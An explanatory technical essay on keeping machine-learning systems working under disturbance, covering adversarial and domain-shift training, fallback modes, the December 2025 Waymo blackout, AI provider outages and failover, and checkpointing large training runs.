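Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training input, y for its correct answer, δ for a change to the input and ε for the limit on the size of that change. For each example, the software searches for the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example. It cannot try every change, so it takes a series of small steps that each raise the loss, and trims the change whenever it exceeds the limit. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, used 40 such steps, so each round of adversarial training takes tens of times as much computation as an ordinary round.

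Adversarial training can provide substantial protection. Zhang, Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks*, tested a network on photographs of 31 kinds of object. An attack designed to produce a particular wrong answer cut its accuracy from 87.7% to 28.9%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 67.3%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 87.7% to 78.9%. The same defence did poorly on a larger set of images when the attack was designed to produce any wrong answer. The researchers tentatively attributed this to an imbalance between the training and test data.

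Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images more when it guards against larger changes. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images was 86.2% after ordinary training, 81.9% after adversarial training against changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness levels, and 76.0% when the limit was 8 levels. Losing ten points of accuracy would not be worthwhile for a factory that inspects castings behind a locked door, but a company that accepts photographs from strangers might find it reasonable.

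Adversarial training reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. On handwritten digits, Dangarikar and Merkel's adversarially trained network scored 98.4% on clean images and 91.2% under a strong attack. These results are weak evidence of how it would perform on harder images, and a network that resists one kind of change may still be vulnerable to others. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that adversarial training tends to worsen a model's other weaknesses. They preferred weight decay, a simple penalty on large weights, because it stayed stable over a wider range of conditions, but they also found that a small model could benefit from both.

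The main alternatives to training for robustness are to hide the information an attacker would use to choose how to alter an input, or to detect altered inputs and reject them. Moskalenko and colleagues consider training for robustness the most promising approach when there is enough computing power, partly because engineers can combine it with the others. They note that detecting altered inputs has proved difficult and resource-intensive.

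### Preparing for changed data

Dim lamps change a photograph much more than adversarial training allows for, though the change is not deliberate. Engineers usually prepare for such changes by training the network on varied conditions. In domain randomisation, they generate synthetic training images with so much variation that real conditions look like another variant. For the castings, they could render the same crack under hundreds of combinations of brightness, angle and surface colour, each with the same label. The network then cannot rely on brightness to find cracks, because brightness no longer correlates with either label.

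Domain adaptation instead uses unlabelled data from the new conditions. The software trains the network to lower the sum of two quantities:

errors on labelled old data + difference between the network's internal representations of old and new data

If the network represents dark and bright photographs alike, what it learned from the labelled bright ones should also apply to the dark ones. This can fail when the proportion of each label changes too. Suppose 2% of the old castings were defective, but a worn mould has raised the share to 20% among the new ones. If the two sets of representations match exactly, a network that rejects 2% of the old castings will also reject 2% of the new ones, and so accept at least 18 defective castings in every 100.

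Ensembles are another way to prepare. A dynamically weighted ensemble gives more weight to the members that best suit the current input. Suppose a network trained on bright photographs estimates a 10% chance of a crack, and one trained on dark photographs estimates 90%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 50%. If the photograph is dark and the second network gets 80% of the weight, the estimate rises to 74%. In another design, each member uses a different feature of the data, and the ensemble drops a member from the vote when its feature drifts.

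These methods work best when the inputs change but the right answers stay the same. Moskalenko and colleagues conclude that the methods can also reduce the effects of limited concept drift, but only in moderately sized models whose inputs don't have too many features.

### Whether the protections combine

In their review, Moskalenko and colleagues overstate the evidence of conflict from the two studies they cite. Duddu and colleagues, cited for the loss of fault tolerance, applied adversarial and fault-tolerant training to separate networks. They mostly inferred fault tolerance from the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, reasoning that a network with a large gap has probably come to depend on a few important weights.

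On CIFAR-10, the gap was 17.2 percentage points after adversarial training, 9.3 after ordinary training and 7.0 after training with a penalty on large weights. The contrast is weaker in the other results. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, adversarial and ordinary training gave gaps of 8.8 and 8.6 points in one type of network and 8.9 and 8.0 in another. With the mildest adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gap was 8.2 points, smaller than with ordinary training. The measure is also doubtful, since a network that gives the same answer to every image has no gap.

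In one direct test, Duddu and colleagues set weights to zero. As they raised the share of zeroed weights from 50% to 90%, accuracy fell by 26.9% in the adversarially trained network and by 1.1% in the one trained with a penalty. The test did not include an ordinary network, and these figures leave out any accuracy lost before the 50% mark. The researchers also did not test flipped bits.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) reported better evidence of a conflict in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits, then searched for harmful changes to the image and the weights at the same time. The adversarially trained network withstood weight changes less well than the ordinary one. Training against weight changes did little to help a network resist altered images.

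Tsai and colleagues also worked out how an error grows as it passes through a network. Each layer can multiply the error by at most the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron. If that sum is 3 in each of two later layers, the error can grow up to ninefold. This holds whether the error began in the image or in a weight, so a penalty that keeps the sums small should help against both. Adding a penalty based on this analysis to adversarial training improved the combined score for both disturbances by about 24% over adversarial training alone. The conflict therefore seems to depend partly on how engineers set up the training.

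*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that small weight changes during adversarial training improved resistance to altered images, while large ones reduced it. The paper attributes the reduction to large changes taking up too much of the network's limited capacity.

Dangarikar and Merkel tested both disturbances together in 2026, again on handwritten digits. They zeroed weights in steps of 10% and found that the adversarially trained network began to lose accuracy on clean images earlier than the ordinary one, with a visible difference beyond 20%. They also pruned some adversarially trained networks beforehand, which means that they removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest. These are the average accuracies of the adversarially trained networks:

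| Weights pruned beforehand | No disturbance | Attack only | 40% of remaining weights zeroed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 91.2% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| 20% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| 40% | 98.3% | 91.3% | 93.6% | 81.1% |
| 60% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 89.1% | 79.0% |
| 80% | 98.3% | 89.6% | 72.4% | 54.8% |

In every row, the two disturbances together reduce accuracy by about 3 to 9 points more than the sum of their separate reductions. An engineer who tested them separately and added up the losses would therefore underestimate the combined loss. However, each figure is an average of only five runs, and the runs varied widely. The 70.4% in the first row has a standard deviation of 31 points, so some networks lost little accuracy while others lost most of it. This variation also makes it hard to tell whether moderate pruning helps. Losing 40% of all weights is also far more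 damage than most hardware faults would cause.

The review's other claim is that domain adaptation reduces resistance to attack. Zhang and colleagues tested three adapted networks, whose accuracy was between 82% and 88% on unaltered photographs and between 35% and 41% under an attack designed to cause any wrong answer. The networks were clearly vulnerable, but so are most networks without adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues did not test an unadapted network for comparison, so their results cannot show that adaptation made the networks more vulnerable. Comparing the three doesn't settle the question either, because the least accurate network on unaltered photographs lost the smallest share of its accuracy under attack, the most accurate lost a larger share, and the second most accurate lost the largest.

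In Zhang and colleagues' results, photographs altered to fool one network reduced a second, similar network's accuracy to 39.4%, almost as low as the 39.1% from photographs altered to fool the second network itself. Photographs altered for a less similar network reduced the second network's accuracy to 44.4%. An ensemble that copes well with dim light because its members handle different conditions may therefore give little protection against an attacker, who can fool several members at once.

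Range limits and error-correcting codes should be the easiest protections to combine with others, because they deal with wrong numbers without changing what the network has learned. Adversarial training, fault-aware training and domain adaptation all change the same weights, so engineers need to test the finished network against the disturbances together. With five severities each of flipped bits, altered images and dim light, for example, they need 15 tests to try each disturbance separately but 125 to try every combination of the three.

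## Running at reduced capability, switching to a backup, or stopping

No training method lets a network find cracks in a completely black photograph. When a disturbance exceeds what a model can withstand, the system has to do less, hand its work to a backup or stop. Graceful degradation works best if engineers set out these options beforehand as an ordered series of modes, with a rule for entering each one and a rule for leaving it. The casting factory might use these (the figures are invented):

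| Mode | What happens | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The network judges 600 castings an hour | | |
| Assisted | The line runs at half speed and inspectors judge doubtful castings | Brightness falls below 80% of normal | Brightness stays above 90% for 15 minutes |
| Manual | Four inspectors judge up to 240 castings an hour | Brightness falls below 40%, or 50 castings are waiting | Brightness stays above 60% for 15 minutes and nothing is waiting |
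| Stopped | No castings leave the factory | Fewer than two inspectors are available | A supervisor approves the restart |

The thresholds for entering and leaving the assisted mode differ on purpose. If both were 80%, a lamp flickering between 79% and 81% would change the speed of the line every few seconds. The waiting time guards against the same problem. IsAIDownNow, a website that tracks AI outages, follows a similar rule. According to its record *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026), the site closes an incident only after everything has looked normal for 15 minutes.

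If the factory shuts the network off completely, it cannot tell whether the network has recovered. In manual mode, the factory can keep the network running without acting on its results, and compare them with the inspectors' before switching back. The rules for switching modes also have to leave enough time for the next mode to take effect. A conveyor stops in seconds, but an operator that needs hours to clear its vehicles from a city has to decide much earlier.

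### Abstaining, answering less precisely and using something simpler

The mildest reduction is to abstain on individual cases. The network judges the castings it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. For a casting that the network would otherwise accept, asking a person is worthwhile when

chance of a crack × cost of missing it > cost of asking

If a missed crack costs €500 and an inspection costs €2, a casting should be inspected when its chance of having a crack is above 2 / 500, or 0.4%. A casting that the network rates 99% likely to be sound should therefore still be inspected. The rule assumes that inspectors never miss a crack and that the network's percentages are accurate, which they may not be for dark photographs.

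Abstaining also requires enough people to handle the referred cases. Suppose the network refers 5% of castings to inspectors in normal light, which is 30 an hour, or half of what one inspector can handle. If failing lamps raise the share to 50% at full speed, the inspectors receive 300 an hour and the factory needs five of them. Each referral is sensible by itself, but a disturbance that affects every photograph produces all the referrals at once. The factory can slow the line until the inspectors catch up, but a system that cannot slow its work needs another plan.

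A system can also give a less precise answer. Suppose the network estimates a 45% chance of a hairline crack, a 40% chance of a gas bubble and a 15% chance that the casting is sound. It cannot reliably name the defect, but the chance of some defect is 85%, which is enough to reject the casting. This only helps if the less precise answer is still useful. For example, knowing only that the casting is defective is little help to an engineer who wants to know which mould to repair.

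If the main model is unavailable or too slow, a smaller model or a fixed rule can take over. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, describes an AI search function that falls back to keyword matching and shows users a notice that the advanced features are offline. The fallback must not depend on what has failed. If a model misses cracks in metal castings because the photographs are too dark, a smaller network that reads the same photographs will miss them too, but a scale that weighs each casting could still find some with missing metal. Fallbacks also go out of date. If nobody has used the keyword search for a year, its index may lack a year's documents, so it makes sense to send it a small share of ordinary requests.

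People are the most flexible fallback, but they lose skills they don't use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators with the hardest situations while taking away their daily practice. According to Thoughtworks, a company may have neglected its documentation and training if a programming team's output halves when its AI coding assistant goes offline. In the factory, inspectors could keep in practice by judging a few castings an hour without seeing the network's output.

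### Handing control to a verified controller

Simplex is a design for machines whose learned controller performs well but is too complicated to verify. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. It adds a simple controller that engineers have shown to be safe under stated conditions, and a monitor that switches to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls used the simpler control laws of the older 747.

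The difficult part is choosing the moment to switch. Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse cart at 2 metres per second, and the verified controller can only brake, slowing the cart by 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × deceleration)

or 2 metres. But switching when an obstacle is 2 metres away would be too late. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the cart may travel for 0.3 seconds between one check and the braking that follows the next. In the worst case the learned controller is speeding up during that time. If it adds 1 metre per second every second, the cart covers 0.65 metres, reaches 2.3 metres per second and then needs another 2.65 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch whenever the distance is below about 3.3 metres.

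The monitor only needs to check that the verified controller could still stop the cart if the switch waited until the next check, not whether the learned controller is right. Even an arbitrarily bad learned controller can't cause a collision as long as the measured distance is correct and the brakes work. Simplex offers no protection if the distance is wrong because the cart's sensor doesn't detect a glass door.

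Caution can make the learned controller useless. In an aisle where a shelf is always within 3.3 metres, the brakes would stay on, so the engineers would have to lower the speed limit or verify a controller that can steer. Simplex also needs a safety limit that engineers can express as a measurement. They can do this for distance, temperature or pressure, but not for whether a casting is cracked.

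### When stopping is safe

Stopping is a good last resort for a conveyor but a dangerous one for an aircraft in flight, and a car falls somewhere in between. J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car in a parking space fits this description well, but a car stopped in a traffic lane might fit it too, even though other vehicles may hit it or be unable to get past.

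In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the concept of a minimal risk condition needs a "floor", a minimum that a stopped vehicle has to meet. Where a car stops affects how regulators and the public should understand its level of automation. At level 4 of the SAE scale, the vehicle deals with its own failures, while at level 3 it relies on a person to take over. Smith places a car that waits for remote help while moving safely or in a minimal risk condition at level 4, but says one that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3. He also regrets that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition".

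The designer of a self-driving car has to compare the risks of carrying on, stopping immediately, and driving to a better place to stop. If a sensor fails on a motorway, driving slowly to the hard shoulder using the remaining sensors may be safer than braking immediately, but it may not be if the brakes are failing. A rule that is safe for one car can also be unsafe when a whole fleet follows it, because other drivers can get around one stopped car at a junction, but 20 stopped cars would block it.

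### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

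Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, and the city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signal outages appear |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation that caused the power cut find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
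| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

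A queue of this kind can get out of hand quickly. If requests arrive at random and one assistant answers them in turn, the average time from request to answer is roughly

handling time / (1 − share of the assistant's time in use)

If an assistant takes 30 seconds to handle each request, a car waits one minute on average when the assistant is busy half the time, five minutes at 90% and 25 minutes at 98%. A large team sharing one queue can keep waits short at higher workloads, but once requests arrive faster than the team can answer them, the queue keeps growing. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. During the outage, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, or about 12 per assistant even before counting other cities. Waymo has not disclosed the actual ratio, and its representatives declined to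 do so at a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Between noon and 11 pm, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA mistakenly reported these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders retrieved the rest, 63 by SFCTA's count. Waymo rightly points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. But the 96% figure doesn't measure how long the cars stood still, so a car that blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives off counts as a success.

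Waymo and the city disagree about the early hours. Waymo reports no notable problems at dark signals before about 5 pm, yet one of its cars was in the firefighters' way at 2:20. One car may not be a notable problem for a fleet of hundreds, and the record doesn't show why it had stopped. Waymo also knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while SFMTA counted at least four incidents. The city concedes that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars and the power cut can be hard to separate. Still, it identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

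The second human fallback, Waymo's telephone line for first responders, failed along with the first. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut caused a surge in both these calls and requests to the remote assistants, so the telephone line was least useful while the assistants were overloaded.

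Suspending the service didn't clear the streets quickly either. Sam Cooper of Waymo's incident response team told the hearing that the company did not pause the service immediately because it lets passengers finish their trips. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company also found that the electricity supplier had been too optimistic about when power would return. Suspending the service was a sensible final fallback, but Waymo did it late, almost an hour after the requests surged and nearly six hours after the first signals went dark.

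Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The distinction is useful but slightly understates the software's role, since engineers had programmed the cars to wait in place for an answer. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested three possibilities: the cars had lost their wireless connection, they had rejected the assistants' suggestions, or Waymo had managed its queue badly when requests exceeded capacity. Waymo's account fits the third best. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answer matters. Freeing the car at the front of a jam first may release five behind it, but an assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that is still blocked.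 Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a kind of triage system.

Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark an area as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026) that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a safety check in the conditions for which Waymo introduced it. Judging whether the shorter queue justifies losing the check would require knowing how many times an assistant told a car not to go, which Waymo has not reported in either of its accounts of the power cut. The change also depends on a message reaching the cars. If a future disaster also takes out the mobile network, the cars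 will need a rule they can apply without help, such as assuming a blackout after several dark signals in a row.

### Retries, circuit breakers and failover

Many companies use a language model that runs on another company's computers, so they need a plan for when that provider fails. The simplest is to try again. This works well for isolated failures, but in an outage the repeated calls tend to fail too, and thousands of customers who retry at once make it harder for the service to recover. Client software should therefore wait longer after each failure, say 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and add a random amount so that the customers don't all return together. It should also limit the number of attempts. If an application, its software library and a gateway each make up to four attempts, one request can become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 calls. (Retrying an action that changes records, such as an order for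 steel, might also carry it out twice.)

Repeated connections from a provider's own systems can also bring a service down. OpenAI attributes one incident to a configuration change that made an internal service connect repeatedly to a shared component, using up capacity that other services needed. Logins and some ChatGPT conversations failed. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, wrongly received error messages for sending too many requests. A client designed to slow down and wait after this error would have done so, although switching to a backup would have been more useful.

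A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a failing service. It starts closed, which means calls go through. If, for example, 10 of the last 20 calls fail, it opens, and every new request goes straight to the fallback. After 30 seconds it lets one test call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes again, and if not, it waits another 30 seconds. Suppose an application receives five requests a second and gives up on each after a minute. Without a breaker, 300 requests will be waiting on the failed service after a minute, whereas an open breaker gives users the fallback almost at once.

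A breaker that counts error messages misses failures that produce none. Its test call can also miss a failure in a feature that the call doesn't use. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?* describes a user's report, on a Monday in November 2026, that ChatGPT was answering messages normally but its Work mode could not create or read simple files. OpenAI's status page listed no incident that day. A test call that only checked for a reply would have succeeded, so a company that depends on file handling should test file handling.

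Failover means sending the requests somewhere else. The options protect against different things:

| Backup | Works when | May fail with the main service if |
|---|---|---|
| Same model on another host | The first host's servers or logins fail | Both hosts use the same data centre, or the model itself is at fault |
| Another provider's model | The first provider's software fails | The providers share computing capacity, or too many users switch at once |
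| Small model on the company's own computers | The internet connection fails | The building loses power |
| Fixed rules or people | No model is available | There is more work than they can handle |

Thoughtworks warns that another provider's model may produce different results, so a company has to keep testing its system with every model it might switch to. The consultancy suggests avoiding this by using the same model from a different host. It also doubts that automatic failover is always worth the added complexity. Backups can even cause outages. Kerravala (2026) reports in *Six days, six outages* that a failure at the business software company Workday in November 2026 affected more than 10,000 companies. An unintended connection between Workday's disaster recovery environment and its working databases caused the failure.

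### How often providers fail

AI services have frequent incidents, most of them probably small. The monitoring service Pulsetic counted more than 100 involving ChatGPT between mid-August and mid-November 2026, or more than one a day, according to IBTimes Australia. The count includes both minor problems with one feature and wide disruptions. 24 Канал's *Слідом за Microsoft збої почалися у Claude* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites analysts at Ookla for critical failures of Claude, Anthropic's model, on 39 days out of 51 in the first quarter of 2026. It is unclear what the 51 refers to, since a quarter has about 90 days.

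Disruptions vary widely in length. OpenAI described a half-hour loss of capacity in March (OpenAI, 2026) and a much longer disruption in July (OpenAI, 2026). IBTimes Australia cites a monitoring site for the 11 November outage. The later figures come from three IsAIDownNow pages: its record for 25 November, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) and *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

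| Date in 2026 | Duration | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | About 30 minutes | Some calls to OpenAI's models, after a scheduling system carried out many queued actions at once |
| 23 July | 6 hours 42 minutes | ChatGPT and other OpenAI services, for some users |
| 11 November | About 10 hours | ChatGPT logins, sign-ups and several features |
| 23 November | 1 hour 18 minutes | Requests to many Claude models |
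| 23 November | 49 minutes | GPT-6 conversations on paid ChatGPT plans |
| 25 November | 4 hours 24 minutes | ChatGPT conversations and some Codex services |

These incidents are not a random sample, so their average would mean little. The durations also do not show how much service users lost. If 5% of requests fail for 4 hours and 24 minutes, the total loss equals a complete outage of about 13 minutes, but a customer whose requests all fail has no service for the full 4 hours and 24 minutes.

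The July outage began with a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers. Services recovered by 11:16 am Pacific time, but the provider's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic then caused a second disruption that lasted until about 2:26 pm. A customer who switched back to OpenAI at the first sign of recovery would have had to switch away again. In another incident, described by OpenAI, a routing change sent too much web traffic to a small part of the available capacity, and ChatGPT was unavailable to affected users for about 40 minutes.

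### Three providers on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of SpaceX's xAI (also known as SpaceXAI), had overlapping outages. Anthropic confirmed errors in three Claude models at 6:23 am Pacific time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok followed at 6:30, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), and OpenAI's trouble started at about 7:43. ITPro reports that OpenAI recovered at 9:15, Anthropic at 9:16 and xAI at 10:05. Some Gemini users also complained, but Google had not confirmed a wide outage when eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* appeared.

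CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* concluded that the available status information did not establish a shared cloud or network failure. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. OpenAI blamed a "routing error". Anthropic announced within about 20 minutes that it had identified a cause, but did not name it in that update, which is reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that it was operating normally.

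The Memphis outage plausibly also affected Claude. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX in Memphis, for which it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, as Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) reports from SpaceX's stock market prospectus. The timing also fits. Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's in the official records, but the order means little because those records show when a company noticed or announced a problem. However, Anthropic also uses other companies' infrastructure, and nobody had confirmed that it was one of the affected partners.

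The evidence for displaced demand is weaker. Some users on X suggested that people who could not use Claude or Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This could happen. If two providers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity, and half of one provider's users switch when it fails, the other needs 105% of its capacity. ChatGPT's trouble also began 80 minutes after Claude's, which would have left time for users to move. But a routing error can cause an outage without any extra users, as happened in OpenAI's earlier incident. Testing the idea would require OpenAI's traffic figures for that morning.

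Coincidence is also possible. At the incident rate Pulsetic counted, a ChatGPT incident of some kind would begin by chance during about one in eight three-hour Claude outages. But most of those incidents would be minor, and the 3 September disruption also involved Grok.

Whatever the cause, switching to a backup provider would have worked poorly. Grok was down for almost all of Claude's outage, so it would have been of little use as a backup. ChatGPT would have worked for the first 80 minutes, but then all three services had problems for about an hour and a half. If the Memphis hypothesis is right, Claude and Grok depended partly on the same buildings despite having separate owners, models and accounts. Both also depended on SpaceX, which rents capacity to Anthropic. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX "might need it back at some point".

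The overlap was partial, since the errors affected only some requests and users. A company might have kept working with another Claude model, though perhaps not an older one. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, reported errors in five Claude models, including versions that Anthropic's first announcement had not listed. Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026) records a disruption of two hours and 14 minutes, during which steps failed for some users' coding agents. Access to other models evidently did not protect every task, because the software or the user still has to switch to them. Recovery was also incomplete for some users. OpenAI noted that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their mobile devices again.

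A second provider is therefore a useful backup, but not automatically an independent one. On 23 November, each provider could have covered for the other, because Claude's problems ended at 11:08 UTC and ChatGPT's did not begin until 15:50. To estimate how often one provider will be working when the other fails, a customer would have to know which data centres, networks and login services they share. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that companies should map these dependencies, but they can do so only if the providers disclose them.

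### Whether the November outages reached AI services

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Workday, US air traffic control, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. Kerravala found no sign that they were related. Microsoft's outage lasted nearly 24 hours and took down its AI assistant, Copilot, along with email and other office software. Microsoft traced it to a bug introduced on its network gateway servers in July. Safeguards that should have kept the problem within one region failed, and it spread worldwide.

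The outage also affected other companies' AI products. 24 Канал reports that Claude's and ChatGPT's connections to users' Microsoft email and documents stopped working. The models had not failed, but without these connections the assistants couldn't open the documents to summarise them.

Claude then also had a failure on 13 November, when users could not log in. NewsBricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026) found no single cause for the day's problems, and 24 Канал considered it unknown whether the login failure was related to Microsoft. Whatever the cause, some staff at an office that had chosen Claude as its backup for Copilot would have been unable to log in that afternoon, and those who could log in might still have been unable to reach their files.

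## Recovering interrupted training runs and model servers

Companies can send their requests elsewhere when their AI provider goes down, but a company whose training run for a large model is interrupted has to resume that same run.

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning thousands of processors work in lockstep and add up their gradients before each update to the weights. If one fails, the sum stays incomplete and the others wait. If the model is too large for one processor, the failed one also held part of the weights, and the run can't continue without them. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, add that the usual communication software needs a full list of participants when it starts. All the processors therefore have to reconnect, even though only one has changed.

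Such failures are frequent because the run stops whenever any processor does:

time between failures of the run = time between failures of one processor / number of processors

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. That is one every 186 minutes, although each GPU accounted for only about one interruption in nearly six years. Failures increase only roughly in proportion to the number of GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for the 16,000-GPU run. Strict proportionality would give about half an hour for the larger run, so some clusters are evidently much more reliable than others.

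### From the failure to the next new step

Recovery has five steps. The times here come from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, which describes the company's recovery system, ByteRobust.

1. Detect the failure. When a GPU drops out, the others may simply wait until a timer expires, by default after about ten minutes. ByteRobust instead checks the hardware every few seconds, and finds a missing GPU in 10 seconds and a crashed network card in 30.
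2. Isolate the faulty machine. This takes 2 to 15 minutes when there is a clear error message. One hang without such a message took engineers more than an hour and a half.
3. Replace it. A scheduler finds a healthy machine and installs the software on it.
4. Reload the last checkpoint. It holds the weights, the running averages that the training software uses to update them, and the run's position in the training data.
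5. Repeat the lost work, which means every training step since that checkpoint.

Replacing, reloading and repeating often took ByteDance more than ten minutes on about 10,000 GPUs.

The faulty machine is hard to find because all the healthy ones have stopped too. Salpekar and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a tool that records which GPU is waiting for which. If A is waiting for B, B is waiting for C, and C isn't waiting for another GPU, C is the likely cause. They deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them. ByteDance's ByteRobust locates faults less precisely. It compares what the program is doing on each machine, and if the machines that differ from the rest belong to the same group, it removes the whole group. This may mean removing eight machines to get rid of one or two faulty ones, but it wastes much less computing capacity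 than leaving more than a thousand machines idle during a longer search.

Many interruptions can be fixed without a new machine. In 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, removing a machine that routine checks had flagged resolved 33% of failures, but trying again resolved 23% and undoing a recent code change resolved 9%.

Reloading can be the slowest step even on a small cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, found that loading the checkpoint and training data took an average of 33 minutes. The storage system ran at only about a fifth of its maximum speed because requests were queuing in the software, so a faster network would probably not have helped much.

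### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints hold up training, and rare ones leave more work to repeat. Let C be the time that saving a checkpoint holds up the run, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving then takes up a share C / T of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, so it wastes T / 2, and this happens once every M. (*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) notes that the average of half an interval holds for any statistical distribution of failures.) Together:

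share of time lost = C / T + T / (2M)

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The loss is smallest where its slope, −C / T² + 1 / (2M), equals zero. This gives T² = 2CM, so

best interval = √(2 × C × M)

J. W. Young published this approximation in 1974, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives it in much the same way. At the best interval, the two terms are equal and the total loss is √(2C / M).

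With Llama 3's 186 minutes between unexpected interruptions and an assumed one-minute checkpoint, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The run would lose about 10% of its time before counting any restart delays:

| Interval between checkpoints | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20.0% | 1.3% | 21.3% |
| 10 minutes | 10.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
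| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| 30 minutes | 3.3% | 8.1% | 11.4% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16.1% | 17.8% |

Misjudging the failure rate somewhat does little harm, since a 30-minute interval loses only one percentage point more than the best one. Restart time hardly affects the choice either. Saxena and colleagues also derive the interval that maximises availability. It depends on restart time, but with a ten-minute restart it is about 21 minutes instead of 19.

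C includes only the time during which training is stopped. If the software pauses training for two seconds to copy the weights, then spends five minutes writing the copy to storage in the background, C is two seconds.

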